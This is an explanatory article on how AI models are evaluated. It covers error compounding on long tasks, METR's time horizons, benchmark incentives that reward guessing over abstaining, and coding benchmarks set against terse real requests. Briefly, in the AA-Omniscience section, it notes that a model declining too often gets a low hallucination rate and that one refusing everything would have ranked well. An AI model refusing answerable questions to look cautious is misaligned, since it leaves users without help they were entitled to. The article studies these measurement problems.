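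For s = 0.5, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a horizon of 69 steps, and one with 99.9% has a horizon of 693. When p is close to 1, −ln(p) is almost equal to the error rate, 1 − p, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would raise the score by 0.9 percentage points.

The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout the task and that the model never recovers from a mistake. To test whether p stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

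They tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give a 50% chance, so the model must have become less accurate after its nearly perfect start.

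The growing length of the conversation or the model's own earlier mistakes could have caused this. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly, even if the previous total was wrong, so it wasn't penalised for earlier mistakes.

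Both causes mattered. When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, the large models became less accurate too. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, because another wrong sum is a likely continuation of a series of wrong sums.

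Qwen3 models in thinking mode didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because thinking models are trained to get answers right rather than just to continue a text, or because their earlier working is removed from the conversation. Removing the earlier turns also helped models without a thinking mode, while asking them to check their answers only partly solved the problem.

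In another experiment, the models received many words at once, and the researchers looked for the longest list that each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without writing out their steps, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get past six words. GPT-5 in thinking mode managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, these lengths would mean an accuracy per step of 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step would then make one model's list 18 times as long as the other's.

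These results show that a model can fail a long task that it understands. They don't measure how long a model could work on an ordinary project, where it may have to choose its own steps and can often undo a mistake. Sinha and colleagues say progress on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. A calculator would also remove most of the task's difficulty.

### Measuring task length in human time

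Most work doesn't divide into equal steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to complete tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. They put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

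The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR paid skilled professionals to do the work and took the geometric mean of the successful times. The AI agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. An agent can make mistakes and still pass if it corrects them, which Sinha and colleagues' formula doesn't allow.

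METR next fits a curve to each model's results. With t for a task's human time, the predicted chance of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit chooses h and β to match the observed results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The value of β says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

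The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count many separate jobs as one long task, because a thousand people could split a thousand one-hour problems between them. By that standard, adding GPT-5's list of 2,176 numbers isn't a long task either, since people could split up the addition.

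### The gap between 50% and 80%

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents? (2025)* draws attention to the large gap between METR's two thresholds. A simple model gives a value to compare it with. If an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of human task time, its chance of success halves over each further period of length h:

P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h)

The 80% horizon is then ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, whatever the failure rate. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives those for GPT-5. The Opus 4.6 figures come from METR's March 2026 note on how modelling choices affect the results.

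| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | just over 1 hour | about 0.1 |
| Constant failure rate | any | 0.32 of the 50% horizon | 0.32 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes close to the simple model, while the two later AI models fall well short of it. One likely reason is that tasks that take people the same time differ in how hard they are for an AI model. Suppose an agent's chance of success halves with every 30 minutes of human time on half of the tasks, and with every 8 hours on the rest. Its 50% horizon is then about 91 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20, a ratio of 0.22, even though its failure rate is constant on each kind of task. METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and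 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The choice of curve also widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few unexpected failures there make the whole curve flatter. When METR counted every Opus 4.6 attempt on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. But the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. This raised the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon from 0.1 to a little over 0.2, so the original ratio partly reflects the fitting method.

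Neither threshold is high enough for work that has to be right nearly every time. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### The 2026 figures and how far to trust them

METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

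The update added much longer tasks, which METR needed. Since May it had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the earlier set. In its January description of that set, METR (2026) reports that it measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. According to the March note, about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The choice of tasks matters even more, and often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. For instance, leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to about 7.

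The growth rate seems more dependable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplies all human times by the same factor shifts every horizon proportionally and doesn't change the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would change the trend, and ErnestScribbler couldn't rule one out, because METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals.

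A horizon of one working week doesn't mean a model can replace an employee for a week. The people METR paid to do the tasks didn't already know the project, so METR compares their times to those of a new hire or freelancer. The tasks in the earlier set also have clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

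The November update included some tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models are also improving at this task. Newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

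Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projected METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. The projected 80% horizon for the best models in September is 26.7 hours. Naam's central estimates of the internal horizon are about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data and about 9 minutes from Google's, so the projection is 133 and 177 times as long, respectively.

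The gap is large, but its exact size is doubtful. Naam converted the 26.7 hours from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so it is not a METR measurement. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length, such as requests nobody could fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of requests were impossible, the 50% horizon of a model with GPT-5's curve would fall from 137 minutes to about 88, but its 80% horizon would fall from 25 minutes to about 5.

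### The same progress as accuracy and as task length

How fast models seem to improve depends heavily on which of these measures a chart shows. In the table, a model's horizon doubles with each row. The other columns show its accuracy on single steps and on 64-step tasks, calculated with the constant-error formula.

| Steps completed with a 50% chance | Accuracy on one step | Accuracy on 64-step tasks |
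|---|---|---|
| 8 | 91.7% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 95.8% | 6% |
| 32 | 97.9% | 25% |
| 64 | 98.9% | 50% |
| 128 | 99.5% | 71% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 84% |
| 512 | 99.9% | 92% |

Progress appears to be running out on a benchmark of single steps, because each improvement adds about half as many points as the last. On the 64-step benchmark, scores barely rise at first, then climb rapidly in a way that could be mistaken for an emergent ability, and finally rise more slowly. The length of task that models can complete grows exponentially throughout.

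Sinha and colleagues argue that task length may be the best guide to economic value, since employers often pay for people's time. But a tenfold rise in METR's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 may not be the same gain in ability as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, finds that the relation between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI has a kink at about 2 to 30 minutes.

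The value of a longer horizon also depends on how long a company's jobs are. When the horizon in the table doubles from 256 to 512 steps, the failure rate on eight-step jobs falls from 2.1% to 1.1%, while the success rate on 512-step jobs rises from 25% to 50%.

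## Whether a wrong answer costs more than no answer

The metrics described so far count a task as failed whether the model got it wrong or declined to attempt it. Accuracy, for example, scores both as 0. But the two outcomes are very different for a company that passes hard requests on to its staff. If the model says it doesn't know, a person can take over, while a wrong answer may go unnoticed.

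### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy gives no credit for either a wrong answer or a blank, so a model with any chance of being right raises its expected score by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this helps to explain hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements that a model presents as fact. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

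Kalai and colleagues explain false statements partly by pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They show that producing valid statements is harder than recognising them, with a pretrained model's rate of false statements roughly at least twice its error rate when it is used to sort valid statements from invalid ones. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from the others. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

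Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but developers compare models on benchmarks that mostly reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench could give any credit for that answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer, but its accuracy is slightly lower. They also tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether its answers were consistent, and declined to answer if they weren't. This reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models, so a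 developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard.

This is good evidence that the incentive exists. It is harder to establish how much of the guessing in current models comes from that incentive, because that depends on how developers train and select models, which they mostly keep private.

### The confidence threshold

The usual remedy is to subtract points for errors, as the SAT, an American university admissions test, once did. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs c points. The expected score from answering is

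p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero when

p > c/(1 + c)

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. To set a threshold t, an evaluator uses a penalty of t/(1 − t).

The following example compares two models on 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 45 |
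| Wrong | 50 | 5 |
| Unanswered | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 45% |
| Right minus wrong | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 9% |

Model A does better on accuracy, and model B does clearly better on the other two measures. With a penalty of c for each wrong answer, A scores 50 − 50c and B scores 45 − 5c, so B is ahead whenever c is more than 1/9, which corresponds to a threshold of 10%. A gives 50 more answers than B but gets only five more right, so its extra answers are useful only to someone who would accept a 10% chance of being right.

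### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark from Artificial Analysis that reports all three measures. The benchmark originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as the name of a court case or the heating value of a fuel.

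The models can't search the web or use other tools. The prompt asks for just the answer and tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than getting the answer wrong. An LLM judge then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. A partially correct answer is accurate but at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the reference is 24.8.

The benchmark's main score, the Omniscience Index, is

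Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

It runs from −100 to 100. Since an error costs as much as a correct answer earns, the index implies a threshold of 50%. The hallucination rate is

Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

When the benchmark launched, GPT-5 at high effort and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, which gave it an index of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it ranked above GPT-5 with an index of about −6. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with an index of 4.8.

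The current version, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains that the company removed questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, so scores aren't comparable with those from the original version. The company also renamed the index Net Score.

### The autumn 2026 results

The table's results for Claude Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), those for GPT-6.2 Astra from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and those for Claude Fable 5.2 from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Each model's reasoning effort is in brackets.

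| Model | Accuracy | Index | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 67 | about 57% | 12 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 65–79% | 44–67 | 59% | 12–21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 48 | 50% | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 54 | 11% | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 46 | 4% | 2 |

The approximate figures, the ranges and the last column follow from the definitions, because the index equals accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers. Astra's ranges also take into account that Artificial Analysis ranks it second on accuracy, behind Fable 5.2.

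Among the four models other than Astra, the more accurate a model is, the higher its hallucination rate. The ranking by index is closer to the ranking by accuracy. Fable 5.2 still leads, but Gemini 4 Carbon moves ahead of Opus 5.5. The difference between the hallucination rates of Fable 5.2 and Astra is too small to mean much. Fable 5.2's rate is based only on the roughly 630 questions it didn't answer correctly, so chance alone gives it a margin of error of about 4 points.

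Leaving aside partially correct answers, about 14% to 24% of the answers Astra gives are wrong, compared with about 21% for Opus 5.5 and 4% for Argon. Astra's rate of 59% is therefore not the share of its answers that are wrong.

A model's effort setting can also change its hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis reports that Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort.

### What a hallucination rate leaves out

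Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, 12 per 100 questions compared with 17. The rate excludes questions the model gets right, so it can rise when a model answers more questions correctly. Suppose a model gets 79 questions right, gets 12 wrong and leaves 9 unanswered. Its hallucination rate is 12/21, or 57%. If it improves and correctly answers one of those nine, the rate rises to 12/20, or 60%.

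This affects the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, which gives accuracy on this benchmark a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. In the example, the extra correct answer lowers the model's combined contribution from 10.04 points to 10.00. A correct answer has this effect when the hallucination rate is more than about twice the share of questions the model doesn't answer correctly, as it is for Fable 5.2. The Omniscience Index doesn't have this problem, because another correct answer always raises it.

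A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining too often, and one that never answers has a rate of 0%. An earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Such a model probably could answer few of the questions correctly, but it rarely guesses. The index only partly protects against this. A model that refused every question would score 0, which Jackson and colleagues note would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. None of them did this, and the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. Leading models now score above 45, so refusing every question would no longer earn a high rank.

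None of these measures shows how many of the unanswered questions a model could have answered. Argon left about half of the questions unanswered or partly answered. Its caution is useful if it would have got most of those wrong, but a drawback otherwise. Evaluators could find out by asking the same questions again and requiring a guess.

### The right penalty depends on the use

Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than giving a wrong weight limit for an elevator. The Omniscience Index subtracts one point for a wrong answer, which suits someone who would act on an answer with a 50% chance of being right. That may be reasonable in a brainstorming session but not in a hospital. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version of their index might subtract only half a point, which would lower the 50% threshold to one third.

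The choice of penalty can change which model wins. The table applies four penalties to the results above.

| Model | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable 5.2 leads under the two smaller penalties. With a penalty of 3, it is practically tied with both Gemini models, since the published figures are rounded. With a penalty of 9, Argon leads, and both Claude models score worse than a model that never answers. These calculations assume that models answer the same questions whatever the penalty. A model told that each error loses 9 points should decline more often, so the last column may be unfair to the models that guess more.

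### Whether models adjust to a stated penalty

The AA-Omniscience prompt says that an error is worse than admitting ignorance, but not how much worse. A model that answers only when it is at least 90% sure follows this instruction, yet it lowers its expected score each time it declines a question it had a 70% chance of getting right. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. Models could then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer more often when the penalty is large.

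For this to work, a model has to estimate its own chance of being right and compare it with the threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a scoring rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can estimate this chance accurately. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reports that the four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' study declined more questions as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than if they had never answered, because the share of their answers that were right was below the threshold.

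Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models on 500 short factual questions. The table shows the average share of questions they declined to answer, with and without an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain".

| Stated threshold | Scoring rule alone | Rule plus the "I abstain" line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

The extra line had a very large effect, while raising the threshold had almost none. Without the line, the models even declined slightly fewer questions when the penalty for errors rose. Even when Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare two numbers, the threshold barely affected their decisions.

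These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the leading models in Kalai and colleagues' study responded better. Still, the result shows a model can decline most questions without following the scoring rule. To test whether a model adjusts for the risk of an error, an evaluator needs to try several thresholds and check that the model declines more often as they rise.

Another option is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had each model answer every question and then estimate how likely its answer was to be correct. A program adjusted these estimates using questions with known answers and kept only the answers whose adjusted estimates were above the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this scored better than the "I abstain" line for all 12 versions. But when Moon fitted the adjustment on one set of questions and applied it to a harder set, at a threshold of 75% the method scored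 worse than never answering. A company that uses this method would need to check it on its own customers' questions.

Even with no scoring rule in the prompt, the "I abstain" line raised the share of questions declined from 4% to 54%. AA-Omniscience includes a similar invitation to abstain with every question, but people who type a question into a chatbot often don't. If larger models respond to such wording in the same way, they may guess more often in ordinary conversations than their hallucination rates on this benchmark suggest, at least when they can't look up the answer.

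## Coding and office tasks given as short requests

Most coding benchmarks give the model a long written report of the problem, which usually includes facts that a hurried request would leave out.

SWE-bench, the best-known of these benchmarks, tests whether an AI agent can fix problems in existing software. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. The agent receives an issue, which is a bug report or feature request, and the project's code from before a developer resolved it. After the agent changes the code, the benchmark runs hidden tests. *UTBoost* (2025) explains that some of these tests failed before the real fix and should now pass, while others already passed and should still pass. A task counts as solved only if the agent's change, or patch, passes all of them.

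The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. OpenAI had 93 developers check 1,699 of them for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. The 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI notes mainly tests simple bug fixes in well-known projects. SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, adds a list of requirements to each description.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reproduces an issue about the mathematics library SymPy. A user reports that creating a two-dimensional point with automatic evaluation turned off fails with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", and includes three lines of code that trigger the error. A developer might type only "fix the imaginary coordinates error with evaluate(False)" to a coding agent, which would then have to find out what triggers the error.

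### What developers ask for

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, mostly Claude Code. The developers chose to log their sessions and publish them alongside their code, so they are early adopters working on public projects.

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) used a smaller, earlier release of this data. They took the first request from each session, kept those that asked for new code or a bug fix, and removed text that the user hadn't written. This left 718 requests, which they compared with 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and Pro. GPT-5.4 sorted the contents of each request and problem into types of information. The table shows the percentage of requests and of problems that contained each type. It leaves out the problem statement, which nearly all of them had.

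| Type of information | Real requests | Benchmark problems |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes: desired behaviour | 5.4 | 73.5 |
| Bug fixes: steps to reproduce the bug | 8.9 | 66.9 |
| Bug fixes: software environment | 3.3 | 25.9 |
| Bug fixes: other context | 26.9 | 47.8 |
| Features: motivation | 8.9 | 96.1 |
| Features: other context | 29.6 | 53.4 |

Among the real requests, 88% contained only a problem statement, sometimes with other context such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark problems contained so little.

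The difference in length is smaller. Real requests averaged 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 in four coding benchmarks. People probably paste in error messages, which Kim and colleagues count as part of the problem statement.

The 88% figure covers only requests that people wrote themselves. Of the 1,589 first requests for new code or bug fixes, 523 were plans that Claude Code had drafted. Kim and colleagues had good reason to remove these from a study of how people write, but a plan probably gives an agent much more information. Requests for new code and for debugging each make up only about 12% of all prompts in SWE-chat. The most common specific request, at 18%, is for help understanding existing code, which SWE-bench doesn't test.

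### The same task with more or less information

To measure the effect of the missing information, Kim and colleagues turned benchmark problems into families of requests. Requests in a family share the same code and hidden tests, and differ only in the information they contain and their writing style. GPT-5.4 first sorted the original text, unchanged, into the types of information above. It then rewrote each part as a casual command, the most common style in SWE-chat.

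A problem was usable only if it included every type of information, although the researchers could add missing details of the software environment. After quality checks, they had 381 families, 192 for bug fixes and 189 for features.

One short request concerns Sphinx, a program for writing documentation. It reads "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing", followed by the error message. The request leaves open whether Sphinx should treat two spellings as separate terms or merge them without an error. The full version also states the desired behaviour.

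In the main comparison, some tasks had only a problem statement and others also had other context, in about the same proportions as in SWE-chat. Seven models attempted every task three times with the same simple agent software. The table gives the percentage of tasks they solved and the change in percentage points for each kind of task.

| Model | Full description | Short request | Change, bug fixes | Change, features |
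|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

Every model solved fewer tasks with the short requests. The average drop was 6.4 points overall, 9.1 for bug fixes and 3.7 for features.

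The ranking changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between scores with full descriptions and scores with short requests. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, but it was 1.0 point behind Qwen3.7 Plus with full descriptions and 0.5 points ahead with short requests. These four scores had standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.2 points between runs. Kim and colleagues report a statistically significant shift of 3.7 points between the two models, but for that test they counted a task as solved if at least two of the three runs succeeded. Averaging all the runs gives a shift of 1.5 points. They also report the test for just one of the 21 possible pairs of models, with a p-value of 0.04, which is weak evidence that the order changed.

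### Which information helps

Kim and colleagues then tested four of the models with other versions of the requests. When they changed only the style, the average score didn't change for bug fixes and fell by 1.8 points for features. None of the eight differences was statistically significant. However, GPT-5.4 rewrote the requests and kept every technical detail, so the results are weak evidence of how models handle requests with typing mistakes or muddled explanations.

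Next they removed one type of information at a time from the bug reports. Removing the other context, the environment and the steps to reproduce the bug lowered scores by 1.8 points in total. Removing the desired behaviour as well lowered them by another 8.0 points, and every model lost between 7.1 and 8.9. For features, removing the motivation lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but most of that came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which lost 7.1.

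Order could have affected this result, since the desired behaviour might matter only when everything else is missing. Kim and colleagues checked this with the two DeepSeek models and found that adding the desired behaviour raised scores by 6 to 10 points whatever else the request contained. Similarly, agents in *AM-Bench* (2026) completed the least work when the goal of a task was missing or ambiguous, and came closest to their normal performance when the constraints were missing or ambiguous.

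The other details may be more useful outside the benchmark. Each agent worked in an environment with the right software already installed, so it had little need for a list of version numbers. The problem statement also still included error messages, which may have reduced the need for separate steps to reproduce a bug.

### Requirements that only the tests contain

An agent shows a weakness when it fails a short request because it missed something a competent developer would have understood. But it can also fail without showing a weakness, by choosing a reasonable behaviour that the hidden tests reject. For example, an agent that merged the two Sphinx glossary terms might satisfy the request and still fail tests that expect separate ones.

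The way Kim and colleagues built the short requests makes the second kind likely. At least 45% of the 381 tasks come from SWE-bench Pro, whose requirements describe the behaviour that its tests check. The researchers merged these requirements into the full descriptions before sorting the text. In a bug report, such a requirement would usually count as desired behaviour, so the short request omits it while the tests still check for it. In a feature request, the behaviour the user wants is the problem statement, so it stays in. This could explain much of the difference between bug-report and feature-request tasks.

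Even Pro's full descriptions leave some requirements out. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. Some have tests that require behaviour the description omits and a developer couldn't reasonably infer, and others have tests that accept only one particular implementation. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation to use Pro in place of Verified.

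Reviewers could separate the two kinds of failure by reading the failed patches and judging whether each was a sensible response to the short request. Until someone does this, the 6.4-point drop measures how often agents miss the behaviour the tests expect, and they may disappoint users less often than that.

Real users can also reply to the agent, whereas RealSWE gives it a single message. In SWE-chat, Claude Code users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. In real use, another message from the user would therefore fix some of the failures in RealSWE. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tests coding agents with a simulated user who follows up in this way.

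The study left out the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. They might be better at inferring the desired behaviour from the surrounding code, though no model can reliably infer a choice that nothing in the code suggests. There was no sign of such an advantage among the seven models tested, since the best lost as many points as any other, but their range of ability was limited.

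The public projects may be in the models' training data, and a model that has memorized the real fix needs less information from the request. The drop could therefore be larger on a company's private code.

### Saving SWE-Bench and CursorBench

*Saving SWE-Bench*, an earlier study by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, also rewrote benchmark issues to resemble how developers talk to coding agents. Kim and colleagues object that it changed several properties of each request at once, so a lower score could come from missing information or a different style. Their own results suggest missing information is the more likely cause.

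CursorBench takes its tasks from real requests rather than rewritten issues. The requests come from coding sessions by engineers at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. According to Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, software traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which gives the benchmark a short request and a solution that a developer kept. One task is an error trace followed by the word "fix", according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, which tests whether the model will question the user.

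Jain argues that public benchmarks handle vague requests badly because they either reject valid solutions or add artificial requirements to rule them out. CursorBench uses AI agents as graders, which could allow for several good answers, but outsiders can't check the grading because the tasks are private. Jain also reports that CursorBench rankings match developers' experience better than public benchmarks do, based on Cursor's own usage data. Cursor has a commercial interest in the results, although its model, Composer 2.5, ranks 73rd of 81.

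Cursor's leaderboard for version 4.0 includes much stronger models than RealSWE does. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 57.8% at its highest reasoning effort and costs $13.43 per task. At low effort, it scores 43.7% and costs $1.17 per task. Each task has only one description, so these scores can't show how much a longer request would have helped.

### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

Tests can also be too lenient. Open-source maintainers normally review a patch before merging it, and may reject code that passes every test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often this would happen to AI-written patches.

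METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had really accepted, and approved only 68% of those. METR therefore adjusted the models' results:

adjusted acceptance rate = share of patches accepted / 0.68

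A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the models' adjusted rates were 24 points below their test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

The 68% is based on only 47 human patches, so its margin of error is about 13 points. If the true figure were 55%, the gap would still be roughly 16 points, so the main result doesn't depend on the exact adjustment. METR also found that acceptance rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but it calls this evidence weak. The difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

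The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. Someone writing a small program for personal use may not care about style, but would care about broken code and unfixed problems, which the tests had missed. *SWE-ABS* (2026) found more evidence of missed faults by adding stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified, which lowered the scores of leading agents by about 11 to 17 points. One agent rose from eighth place to second, and another fell from 15th to 22nd.

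The models in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, so the result doesn't show that the models were unable to write acceptable code. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they would normally have, and newer models may do better.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, used acceptance by maintainers as the metric. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 projects helped write 150 tasks and decided which faults would make them reject a patch. A patch with any of these faults scores 0, and other patches earn points for quality.

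In one task, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The program printed exactly the right text, so an ordinary test of its output would have passed. The patch still failed, because a later change to the function would have affected only the first line.

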